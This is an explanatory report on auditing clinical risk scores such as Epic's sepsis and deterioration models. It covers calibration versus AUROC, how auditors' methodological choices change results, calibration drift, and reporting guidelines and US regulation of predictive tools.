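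The pattern was the same at a lower threshold of 37.4. It caught half of the deteriorations, but only 2.1% of the predictions above it were correct. Byrd and colleagues thought poor calibration might be expected from an ordinal model, and took it as a reason for hospitals to use two thresholds instead of one.

The index ranked patients better than it estimated their risk. Its AUROC was 0.759 when the team tested every prediction and 0.685 when they used each patient's highest score. Patel and colleagues pooled seven other studies and got 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Epic's claim about ranking has therefore mostly held up outside the company, even though the index's risk estimates were far too high at Minnesota.

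This makes the Deterioration Index a good candidate for recalibration. A hospital could convert the scores above 68.3 into risks that average 10%, and they would then be well calibrated in the audit. But nurses would get the same alerts, and nine out of ten would still be false. Raising the PPV much above 10% would take a better model or better data.

Recalibrating the score with a single correction for all patients could also leave errors in particular groups. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and PPV, flagged patients under 60 were 1.56 times as likely to deteriorate as flagged patients aged 60 or over. The share of deteriorations the model caught among younger patients was 0.56 times the share among older ones. This suggests that the same score meant a higher risk in a younger patient.

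Even a perfectly calibrated index might not have helped many of these patients. Byrd and colleagues reviewed 50 cases by hand and found no preventable deterioration. In most of them, staff already knew the patient was critically ill or had appropriately moved the patient to intensive care for closer monitoring.

### Version 2 and its moving threshold

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained the model on its own past patients. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

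| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The score is not a percentage risk, and it was too high at all four sites when read as one. At Emory, every flagged patient had a score of at least 37, so at least 37% of them should have developed sepsis if the scores were percentage risks, but 25% did. The rate should have been at least 35% at MetroHealth, where it was 20%, and at least 29% at Oregon, where it was 26%. Michigan came closest, with 13% against a minimum of 14%, but many of the flagged patients there must have scored well above 14, so the real gap was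 more than one percentage point.

The alerts were live at these sites, so clinicians' responses may have affected the results. But Tuttle and colleagues' Boston data came from silent mode, and the PPV was lower than the threshold score there too.

The size of the error also depends on the period the prediction is supposed to cover. When Wong and colleagues tested each prediction separately, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of those above the threshold, and within 12 hours for 3% to 5%.

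The threshold's shift from 14 to 37 is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks. Even a perfectly calibrated score would need different thresholds at different hospitals to catch 60% of cases, because it would give higher risks where cases are easier to recognise. Michigan had the lowest AUROC of the four sites as well as the lowest threshold, as one would expect if its data were less predictive and the model's predictions therefore stayed closer to the average. Each site also ran a differently trained copy of the model, so there is no reason to expect a score of 20 to mean the same thing at each. That score would trigger an alert at Michigan's threshold but fall far short of Emory's.

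To interpret a score, a clinician therefore needs a local table that converts scores to observed sepsis rates. The hospital can build this table from its own audit data, which is a form of recalibration.

Local training also left differences between sites in how well the model ranked patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that begins in hospital. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. The two sites with only a tertiary centre, which takes the most complex patients, had the lowest AUROCs. Version 1 had likewise done worst in hospitals with sicker patients.

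Version 2 was still a clear improvement. The sites kept version 1 running in the background, and on the same patients its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 performed better at every site and every threshold. Unlike version 1, it also maintained its performance fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

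The team plotted calibration separately for each site and put the plots in the supplement. The main results table gives AUROC, sensitivity, specificity, PPV and lead time, but no measure of calibration.

### Why AUROC dominates the comparisons

What a study puts in its main table matters because later reviewers can only combine numbers. Byrd and colleagues also put their calibration curves in a supplement and described them in a sentence. Ostermayer and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues reported no calibration results. Patel and colleagues had so few calibration numbers that they pooled only AUROC. They also excluded any study that did not report an AUROC, so their review would have left out an audit that measured only calibration.

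The result is that reviewers can compare Epic's claims with outside evidence on ranking and on little else. Patel and colleagues did so for five of Epic's tools:

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC from outside studies | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
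| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Patient no-show | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The results vary so widely that an average is a poor guide for any one hospital. Some of the spread comes from testing the tools on unusual groups. The lowest readmission figure, for example, comes from 467 patients who were receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, which would make the pooled figures overstate how well the tools perform.

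A vendor that predicted the average risk for every patient would do very badly in these comparisons, because its AUROC would be 0.50. At least in the published literature, the pressure on vendors has been to rank patients well. But a vendor could halve the spread of its predictions on the logit scale without changing its AUROC, and most of the 22 studies would not have detected that, or risks that were several times too high.

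In independent checks, other vendors' products also tend to perform worse than advertised. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a model at two emergency departments of a large paediatric health system. When a child's score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted clinicians to meet for a "sepsis huddle". With the threshold and alert timing that clinicians experienced, the model performed worse than the vendor had reported.

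The alerts may still have helped. After the launch, the average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline statistically significant change, and the time to the first fluid bolus fell by 16.7 minutes. Before the launch, 45 of 741 children with sepsis died within 30 days, compared with 52 of 1,114 afterward, a difference that could be due to chance. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the model's effect from other changes over those years.

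Calibration is especially hard to judge for this kind of model because sepsis is rare in children. It occurred in only 0.34% of visits after the launch, so a score that gave every child a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.0034. An auditor would need about 59,000 visits to collect 200 cases. The rate had risen from 0.28% before the launch, so a score whose predictions still averaged 0.28% would have an O:E of about 1.2, even if it had been perfectly calibrated when the hospital tested it.

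### Calibration drift

A score's calibration can get worse over time even if nobody changes the score. If better treatment halved every patient's odds of developing sepsis, Score A would still predict 40 cases in 1,000 stays, but only about 22 would occur, so its O:E would fall from 1 to 0.55. Its AUROC would barely change, from 0.77 to 0.78, because the ranking of patients by risk would stay the same. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would therefore miss the loss of calibration.

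Researchers have known for years that a score's performance can change over time. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, cites Minne and colleagues, who found such changes in a version of SAPS II, a score that estimates the risk of death in intensive care, even though researchers had customised it. He also cites Finlayson and colleagues' view that shifts in medical data are "the rule rather than the exception".

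Kopanitsa followed four unnamed clinical AI systems from different areas of medicine, all in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. He compared each system's performance in the organisation's validation with its performance during the first six months of use and afterwards, tracking AUROC, calibration slope and calibration intercept monthly. He excluded any system that the organisation had retrained or given a new threshold during the study, so changes to the software could not account for the results.

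Calibration drifted in all four systems, often before any detectable change in discrimination. The decline was more strongly associated with changes in hospital workflow, such as which data were available and how late they arrived, than with changes in the patients. Mass General Brigham treated a blank oxygen field as room air, which suggests how this could happen. If a ward started recording oxygen in a field that the sepsis model didn't use, patients on oxygen would appear to be on room air and their scores would fall.

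Kopanitsa recommends watching for missing and late inputs because they show up immediately, whereas outcomes can take a long time to reach the record. His evidence comes from only four systems at one organisation. Clinicians were using the outputs of all four, so some of the drift may have come from clinicians acting on the predictions.

Some kinds of drift are harder to repair than others. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care patients in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the overall risk changes but each predictor keeps its relative weight, so re-estimating the baseline risk is enough. In structural drift, the weights become wrong and the model needs to be rebuilt.

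In the Silesian data, the researchers fitted a model to one period and tested it on another. It still ranked patients as well as before, and its calibration slope stayed close to 1. Only the intercept moved, and the model predicted too many deaths. The model held up this well even though 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed significantly between the earlier and later years, because the changes in individual predictors partly cancelled each other out. The researchers' model was not a vendor's product, but the result suggests that a hospital should try the cheaper repair of adjusting the intercept before paying for a new model.

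*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* uses several years of real hospital data to simulate a model that predicts which children will need admission. With weekly retraining, the model's ECE was 0.031 and its calibration intercept was 0.034. With no retraining, the ECE was 0.052 and the intercept 0.321, while the Brier score rose only from 0.113 to 0.123. On the usual sign convention, an intercept of 0.321 means that a child given a 20% risk of admission had an actual risk of about 26%. An intercept update would correct that part of the error without retraining the model.

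## How the auditor's choices change the result

A risk score's audit results can change substantially with the same software and patients, depending on the auditor's choices. For a sepsis score, the auditor has to decide what counts as sepsis, which of a patient's many scores to test, which patients to exclude, and whether to count scores from after treatment began. These questions rarely have one right answer, and some answers make the vendor's score look better.

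### What counts as sepsis

Epic and the University of Michigan got different AUROCs for version 1 of the sepsis model partly because Epic relied on billing codes and on when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the university's news service that departments and hospitals bill differently, and that a model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, and they miss some cases.

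Epic's definition helps Epic, because antibiotic orders also raise version 1's score. When a doctor's suspicion feeds into both the score and the outcome, the two tend to agree. Epic did not defend the definition in the reply that Jercich quoted.

A study by Cull and colleagues, cited by Dutta and colleagues, fits this explanation. Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, against 0.63 at Michigan. The two studies took place at different hospitals, though, so the sepsis definition may not account for the whole gap.

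Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by checking the version 2 scores from Mass General Brigham's silent run against three definitions of sepsis.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Clinical research | Medicare's hospital quality reporting | Surveillance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| What marks the onset | Culture or antibiotics | Two or more signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
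| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

A vendor would pick SEP-1 to get the highest AUROC and Sepsis-3 to get the fewest false alarms. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1 even though the hospital had trained it on Sepsis-3, probably because SEP-1 depends on abnormal vital signs and test results, which are among the model's inputs. The PPV was higher under Sepsis-3 largely because more than twice as many patients meet that definition as meet SEP-1.

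The definition of sepsis matters even more for calibration. If the hospital recalibrated the score so that it predicted exactly the 5,832 Sepsis-3 cases, an auditor using SEP-1 would get an O:E ratio of 0.41 and conclude that the score predicted about two and a half times as many cases as occurred. An auditor using the Adult Sepsis Event would get 0.67. No score can be calibrated to all three definitions at once, so a claim that a sepsis score is calibrated means little unless the vendor names the outcome.

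Naming the sepsis definition may not be enough, because researchers apply the same definition differently. For Sepsis-3, Tuttle and colleagues measured organ dysfunction with qSOFA, a short bedside checklist. Wong and colleagues used the full SOFA score, which also uses laboratory results, and required at least two doses of antibiotics.

Both teams also counted a patient as a case only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a score flagged a patient whose sepsis nobody treated, the audit would record a false alarm. This penalises a score for finding patients whom doctors miss and favours one that follows doctors' suspicions.

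Auditing a score against a convenient outcome can also hide unequal care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a score that helped health systems choose patients for extra support. The score predicted future healthcare costs. Black and white patients with the same score had about the same later costs, but the Black patients were considerably sicker. Health systems had been spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so predicted cost understated Black patients' need for care.

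An auditor who compared that score with costs would have found it well calibrated for both groups, but one who compared it with illness would have found that it underestimated Black patients' needs. Using costs suits a vendor because billing records are plentiful and tidy, and it suits anyone whose main concern is spending.

Deterioration scores have a similar problem. Byrd and colleagues point out that their hospitals might send white patients to intensive care sooner than equally ill American Indian patients. A score that correctly gave these patients the same risk would then look miscalibrated in at least one group, because the outcome depends partly on the hospital's decisions.

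### One score per stay or all of them

A three-day stay generates nearly 300 scores, and an auditor can test every one or keep only the highest. The AUROC of 0.86 and PPV of 14.5% in the Boston data came from the highest score per stay. When Tuttle and colleagues tested every prediction instead, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

The per-stay analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for those who did not. This is common practice, and Tuttle and colleagues explain why it tends to inflate the AUROC. The auditor can only pick the right eight hours by knowing when sepsis will start, which nurses on the ward don't know. Earlier false alarms in the same stay are also left out, so if a patient triggers an alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday,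 Monday's alert does not lower the AUROC.

Length of stay also affects the result, because a patient who goes home after a few hours has little time to trigger a false alarm. The median Boston stay was 4.7 hours without sepsis and 6.8 days with it.

Comparing patients' highest scores over periods of different lengths can raise the AUROC even when the score is useless. Suppose the software gave each patient a new random number every 15 minutes. A 4.7-hour stay without sepsis would produce about 19 numbers, and the eight hours before a case of sepsis would produce 32. The highest of 32 random numbers exceeds the highest of 19 about 63% of the time, so the score would have an AUROC of 0.63. Real scores change more slowly, and many patients develop sepsis less than eight hours after arriving, so the true effect is smaller.

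Length of stay can also lower the AUROC. If the patients without sepsis stayed for three days, each would get 288 random numbers, and the AUROC would be 0.10. A stay-level AUROC therefore depends partly on how long the hospital keeps its patients.

The figure of 0.62 depends on how Tuttle and colleagues calculated it. For each hour from the second hour of a stay onwards, they took the highest score of the previous two hours, checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours, and then averaged the results across hours. An alert nine hours before onset counted as false. Because they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay, the model's higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins, also did not raise the figure.

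Other teams found a smaller gap. Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction with an eight-hour window. Wong and colleagues found that the AUROC per prediction, with a four-hour window, was 0.03 to 0.07 lower than the AUROC per stay at the four health systems they studied. Both teams tested locally trained models. Tuttle and colleagues did not, and their 0.62 is best read as the result of one strict method applied to an untuned model.

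According to Byrd and colleagues, Epic first validated the Deterioration Index per hospital stay and reported an average AUROC of 0.801. In late 2022 it switched to testing every prediction, because this "more accurately represents the experience clinicians have when using the model", and the reported AUROC fell to 0.710. The switch to a less flattering method counts against the idea that vendors always choose the method that suits them best.

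The switch also changes how outside audits of the index compare with Epic's claims. The pooled AUROC of 0.79 in Patel and colleagues' review is close to Epic's old figure and well above its current one. Whether the index performs as well as Epic claims depends on which figure a reviewer uses and on how each outside study counted.

In Minnesota, the index did better per prediction than per stay, the reverse of the Boston result for sepsis. Patients who deteriorated did so a median of 68 hours after arrival, and the others stayed a median of three days, so both groups had about as much time to reach a high score. The index also ranked patients best shortly before they deteriorated, with an AUROC of 0.782 for events within three hours and 0.707 for events within 72 hours, and the per-stay analysis counted events at any time after the highest score. In another large validation that Byrd and colleagues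 cite, the index did better per stay, with AUROCs of 0.821 to 0.863 per stay and 0.768 to 0.780 per prediction.

Whether an auditor counts hospital stays or individual predictions changes what a calibrated score means to the person reading it. At the threshold of 25 in Boston, 14.5% of flagged stays involved sepsis, but sepsis followed within eight hours for only about 4% of flagged predictions. A hospital that wanted to show nurses a patient's risk instead of a raw score could defend either figure. A manager deciding how many patients to put on a sepsis watchlist needs the figure for stays, while a nurse deciding whether to interrupt a doctor now needs the figure for predictions. Vendors gain from reporting only the figure for stays, because it makes the alerts look more than three times as accurate.

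Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger early false alarms, which then mute the alerts that would have come at the right time. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low. An audit of the remaining alerts therefore reflects the hospital's settings as much as the vendor's model.

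### Which patients the auditor leaves out

Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a complete blood count. The exclusion removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% at Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

The sensitivity figures leave out the excluded patients, so the 60% caught at each site's threshold covers only the remaining sepsis cases. If the excluded patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan.

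An auditor can reasonably exclude patients who already have sepsis when they arrive. No software can give early warning of sepsis in these patients, and a vendor can reasonably object to a test on patients for whom it told hospitals not to use the score. But a hospital deciding whether it still needs nurses to screen new arrivals wants the lower figure, which includes these patients.

The exclusion also changes the event rate used to recalibrate a score. Michigan's sepsis rate was 5.9% before the exclusion and 4.1% after. If Michigan recalibrated the model on the remaining patients, the average prediction would match 4.1%, and an audit that applied the same exclusion would find nothing wrong.

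The exclusion rate depends partly on how quickly the hospital's staff draw and process blood. The audit therefore excludes more of the difficult cases at a hospital with a slow laboratory, although having no usable score in time should worsen that hospital's result. For consistency, Wong and colleagues also removed the same patients from the results for version 1, although Epic's first-hour rule does not apply to that version. The comparison between the two versions therefore leaves out a group that only version 1 was meant to score.

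Tuttle and colleagues did not apply Epic's rule, but they dropped 119 stays in which the first score came at the moment sepsis began, about one in ten of their sepsis cases.

The auditor's choice of which patients to include can matter even more. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Most such patients are easy to rank as low risk. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department. The AUROC per prediction over eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

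Differences in length of stay may partly explain why AUROCs varied between Wong and colleagues' sites. The two sites with the highest AUROCs, Emory and MetroHealth, had median stays of 0.2 days, compared with 0.9 days at Michigan and 1.25 days in Oregon. A vendor therefore benefits from an audit that includes every patient who arrives, however short the stay. A hospital that plans to use the alerts on its wards should ask for the AUROC for ward patients.

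### Scores from after treatment began

A score that rises after a doctor has already suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics gives the doctor no new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's performance came from such scores. They studied 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as signs that clinicians had begun to act. At least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis in 84.8% of the sepsis stays.

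They then took the highest score from each stay, using three different cut-off times and the hospital's alert threshold of 6:

| Scores included | AUROC | PPV | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so with the strictest cut-off, a patient with an alert was no more likely to have sepsis than one picked at random. The drop was largest (to 0.53) when the cut-off was the blood culture order and smallest (to 0.61) when it was the fluid order.

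Some of the decline occurs because less information is available early in a stay. The median number of clinical orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria. To separate this effect from that of copying doctors, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's.

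The strictest test probably makes AUROCs too low. It ignores a sepsis patient's scores after the first order, which leaves few from which to take the highest, while a patient without sepsis who never had such an order keeps every score until discharge. As with the random numbers, this lowers the AUROC of any model. The comparison with the simple model is therefore better evidence than the 0.47 itself, and it suggests that version 1 relied more on clinicians' behaviour than a model of the patient's condition would.

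Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said the model's data probably encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic's spokesperson said several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. That may be true, but it does not contradict the measurement. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests version 1 improved outcomes, a before-and-after comparison that used billing codes to identify sepsis. If hospitals start billing milder cases as sepsis, mortality among patients billed as having sepsis will fall whether or not the alerts work.

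Version 2 does better under this kind of test, with its AUROC falling by only 0.01 to 0.03 at Wong and colleagues' four sites. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline under Sepsis-3 when they stopped at the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order, which seems inconsistent with their conclusion that performance did not significantly degrade. Precision rose at the same time, so this cut-off may also have changed the mix of patients in the comparison.

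A sepsis alert that comes before Sepsis-3 onset may still come too late to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Version 2's median warning before Sepsis-3 onset was 3.4 hours at Mass General Brigham and 2 hours in the Boston data. Eight cases are too few to estimate the interval precisely, but the typical alert seems to arrive after many clinicians would already have wanted to treat. A vendor that measures lead time from Sepsis-3 onset can therefore advertise hours of early warning for alerts that doctors would consider late.

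## What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

None of the guidelines and laws described here sets a minimum level of calibration for sepsis scores. The guidelines for researchers mention calibration, but researchers can ignore them. The laws that bind vendors and hospitals mostly let them choose how to measure performance, so a vendor can often comply by reporting only an AUROC. The rules also differ on whether anyone has to check a score after a hospital starts using it.

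### Checklists for researchers

TRIPOD is a checklist of what a study of a prediction model should report. Collins, Reitsma and colleagues introduced it in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (2015), in response to overwhelming evidence that such studies were poorly reported. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with a 27-item checklist that covers both regression and machine learning. Its 34-person team included Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who audited version 1 of Epic's sepsis model.

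Four parts of the new checklist bear directly on calibration:

- **Item 12e:** researchers specify every measure and plot they used to evaluate the model and explain the choice. The examples in the item are discrimination, calibration and clinical utility.
- **Item 12f:** they describe any updating of the model, such as recalibration, whether for all patients or for particular groups or settings.
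- **Item 23a:** they report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.
- **Item 24:** they report the results of any updating, including how the updated model performed.

Other items cover the choices that changed the results of the sepsis audits, such as how the researchers defined the outcome, what period they measured it over, and how they justified their sample size.

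Item 12e mentions calibration only as an example, so a researcher could argue that a study reporting just an AUROC complies. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a 2024 guide to testing a model on new patients, interprets TRIPOD as requiring studies to report at least discrimination and calibration, with calibration both plotted and quantified. The guide also recommends plotting the distribution of predictions, which would expose the problem with Score B.

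TRIPOD+AI sets no performance threshold, since it covers only what researchers report. A study that fully described Score C's inflated predictions would comply. Researchers have to follow the checklist only when a journal requires it, and it doesn't cover the unpublished checks that vendors and hospitals run for themselves.

Compliance with the original TRIPOD was poor. In 2019, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression (*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*). Ninety per cent used the AUROC, and 79% did not address calibration. In 2022, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues checked 152 machine learning studies against the TRIPOD checklist (*Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*). The median study met 39%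 of the items, and only about 6% of studies fully reported the model's predictive performance.

Both reviews predate TRIPOD+AI, and it is too early to tell how much the new version has helped. The 2026 audit by Wong and colleagues included calibration results, but the one by Tuttle and colleagues did not.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is for people who judge studies, such as systematic reviewers. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* describes its 16 questions about model development and 18 about model evaluation. Both sets cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. When reviewers answer "no" or "probably no" to an evaluation question, they rate the area it covers as having a high risk of bias.

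The analysis questions in the original 2019 PROBAST required reviewers to judge whether researchers had evaluated the relevant performance measures appropriately. Under the accompanying guidance, the answer was "no" if a study tested calibration only with a goodness-of-fit test such as Hosmer–Lemeshow. A missing or weak calibration check can therefore count against a study in a PROBAST assessment, whereas TRIPOD attaches no such consequence.

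The risk-of-bias rating applies to the study rather than the risk score, so quoting "low risk of bias" as praise for a score misreads the tool. A careful audit of Score C would be rated at low risk of bias even if it found that the score performs terribly, and a vendor's sloppy study of Score A would be rated at high risk however well that score performs.

### The label on predictive tools in American health records

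In a 2021 survey cited in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of American hospitals had health record software certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program. ONC can therefore influence almost every hospital by regulating a few software companies.

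ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) added requirements for predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the rule's definition of these tools, which covers decision support built on models that "derive relationships from training or example data". Epic's sepsis and deterioration models fit this definition.

From January 2025, a developer that supplied such a tool with its certified software had to let users see 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a physician's website, lists what they covered, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. ONC later called this an AI model card, and the California Department of Justice has compared it to a nutrition label.

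Calibration was not one of the 31 attributes. The performance attributes covered the tool's "validity" and "fairness" in test data from the same source as the training data, in data from elsewhere, and in the hospital's own data. The rule did not specify which statistics developers had to use, so they could report an AUROC for validity. They could also mark the results from outside and local data as unavailable. A hospital could therefore receive a fully compliant label and still not know whether about 10% of its own patients with a predicted risk of 10% had the outcome.

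HTI-1 also required developers to analyse the tool's risks, including risks to its validity, and to take steps to reduce them. This was the closest federal certification came to a check after launch, but it did not require developers to audit the score at each hospital.

### Why ONC removed the label

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the label became compulsory, ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove both requirements. Comments closed on 27 February 2026. ONC released the final rule on 26 October, and both requirements end on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic.

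ONC gave way on many of its other proposed cuts, removing 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the planned 34. TechTarget reported that the American Hospital Association had objected to losing both the privacy and security criteria and the model card. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements but removed the whole model card.

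The California Department of Justice (2026) objected to ONC's proposal on the last day for comments, answering each of its reasons. ONC's main reason was that nobody used the label. It wrote that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background for it, and that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one attribute.

California replied that hospitals wanted the information. The state began asking hospitals about their commercial decision tools in August 2022. Many said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they generally had little insight into how vendors built their models. California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses from its members rated transparency as important.

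Neither side had good evidence about whether people used the labels. Members of a coalition for responsible AI were always likely to call transparency important, and their wanting a label doesn't show that they would read it. ONC relied on the lack of published evidence about a requirement that was less than a year old.

Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the label, and some of them argued that ONC was counting the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians read the label at the bedside, but says it was mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. That is the stronger argument for calibration, because a committee can refuse to buy a score with a calibration slope of 0.6 or ask for a recalibrated one, while a nurse on a night shift can't do much about it.

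ONC also argued that the label burdened developers of certified records but not other healthcare technology companies, and that removing it would help innovation. The first point is fair, since a sepsis score from a company that did not make certified record software could escape the requirement even if it did the same job as Epic's. But ONC could have fixed that by widening the rule, and a gap in coverage does not show that the label was useless where it applied.

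HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, which Pennic breaks down as $108.1 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 7%. That figure covers all the criteria that ONC removed or revised, so it can't be compared with the value of the model card alone. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several of the changes as good for developers and providers, but it didn't mention the model card in its statement.

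In the final rule, ONC added that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. This only works if those two cover the same algorithms as ONC's rule, and Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision tools inside the electronic health record fall outside the FDA's review.

One objection, The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), proposed making the attributes machine-readable and giving each version of a model its own set, so that hospitals, insurers and accreditors could check them continuously. Labeling each hospital's version would make sense for version 2 of the sepsis model, because hospitals train it on their own patients and a single national label would describe a model that no hospital runs. A field for local calibration would have made such a label far more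 useful, but HTI-1 never had one.

After 28 December, hospitals that want this information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, ask for them again with every model update, and keep records of overridden alerts. Large health systems can probably get these terms, but a small hospital buying a standard package from a dominant vendor has less leverage.

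### Clearance by the Food and Drug Administration

The FDA regulates some software as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about the patient, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

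A sepsis alert has trouble meeting the last condition, because a nurse can't easily review how a model weighed 66 inputs while a patient may be deteriorating. In September 2022, the FDA issued guidance interpreting the exemption, and its examples of regulated devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. A January 2026 revision was more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation, but it still treated these urgent alerts as devices.

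FDA guidance gives the agency's view and is not legally binding. The law binds whoever makes the device, and the FDA decides when to enforce it. Epic's sepsis model could therefore stay in use without clearance, even though the FDA's examples describe something very similar.

Companies that do apply to the FDA usually take the 510(k) route, as Bayesian Health did for its sepsis monitor. A device with no predecessor can go through the De Novo route, in which the FDA decides whether its benefits outweigh its risks and, if they do, creates a category that later devices can use for comparison.

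The FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route in April 2024. The software uses blood tests, vital signs and other patient data to place patients with a suspected infection in one of four risk bands. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (2024), Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.81 in hospitals that had not supplied the development data. They also gave each band a likelihood ratio, the factor by which being in that band multiplies a patient's odds of sepsis. The ratios ranged from 0.1 in the lowest band to 8.3 in the highest.

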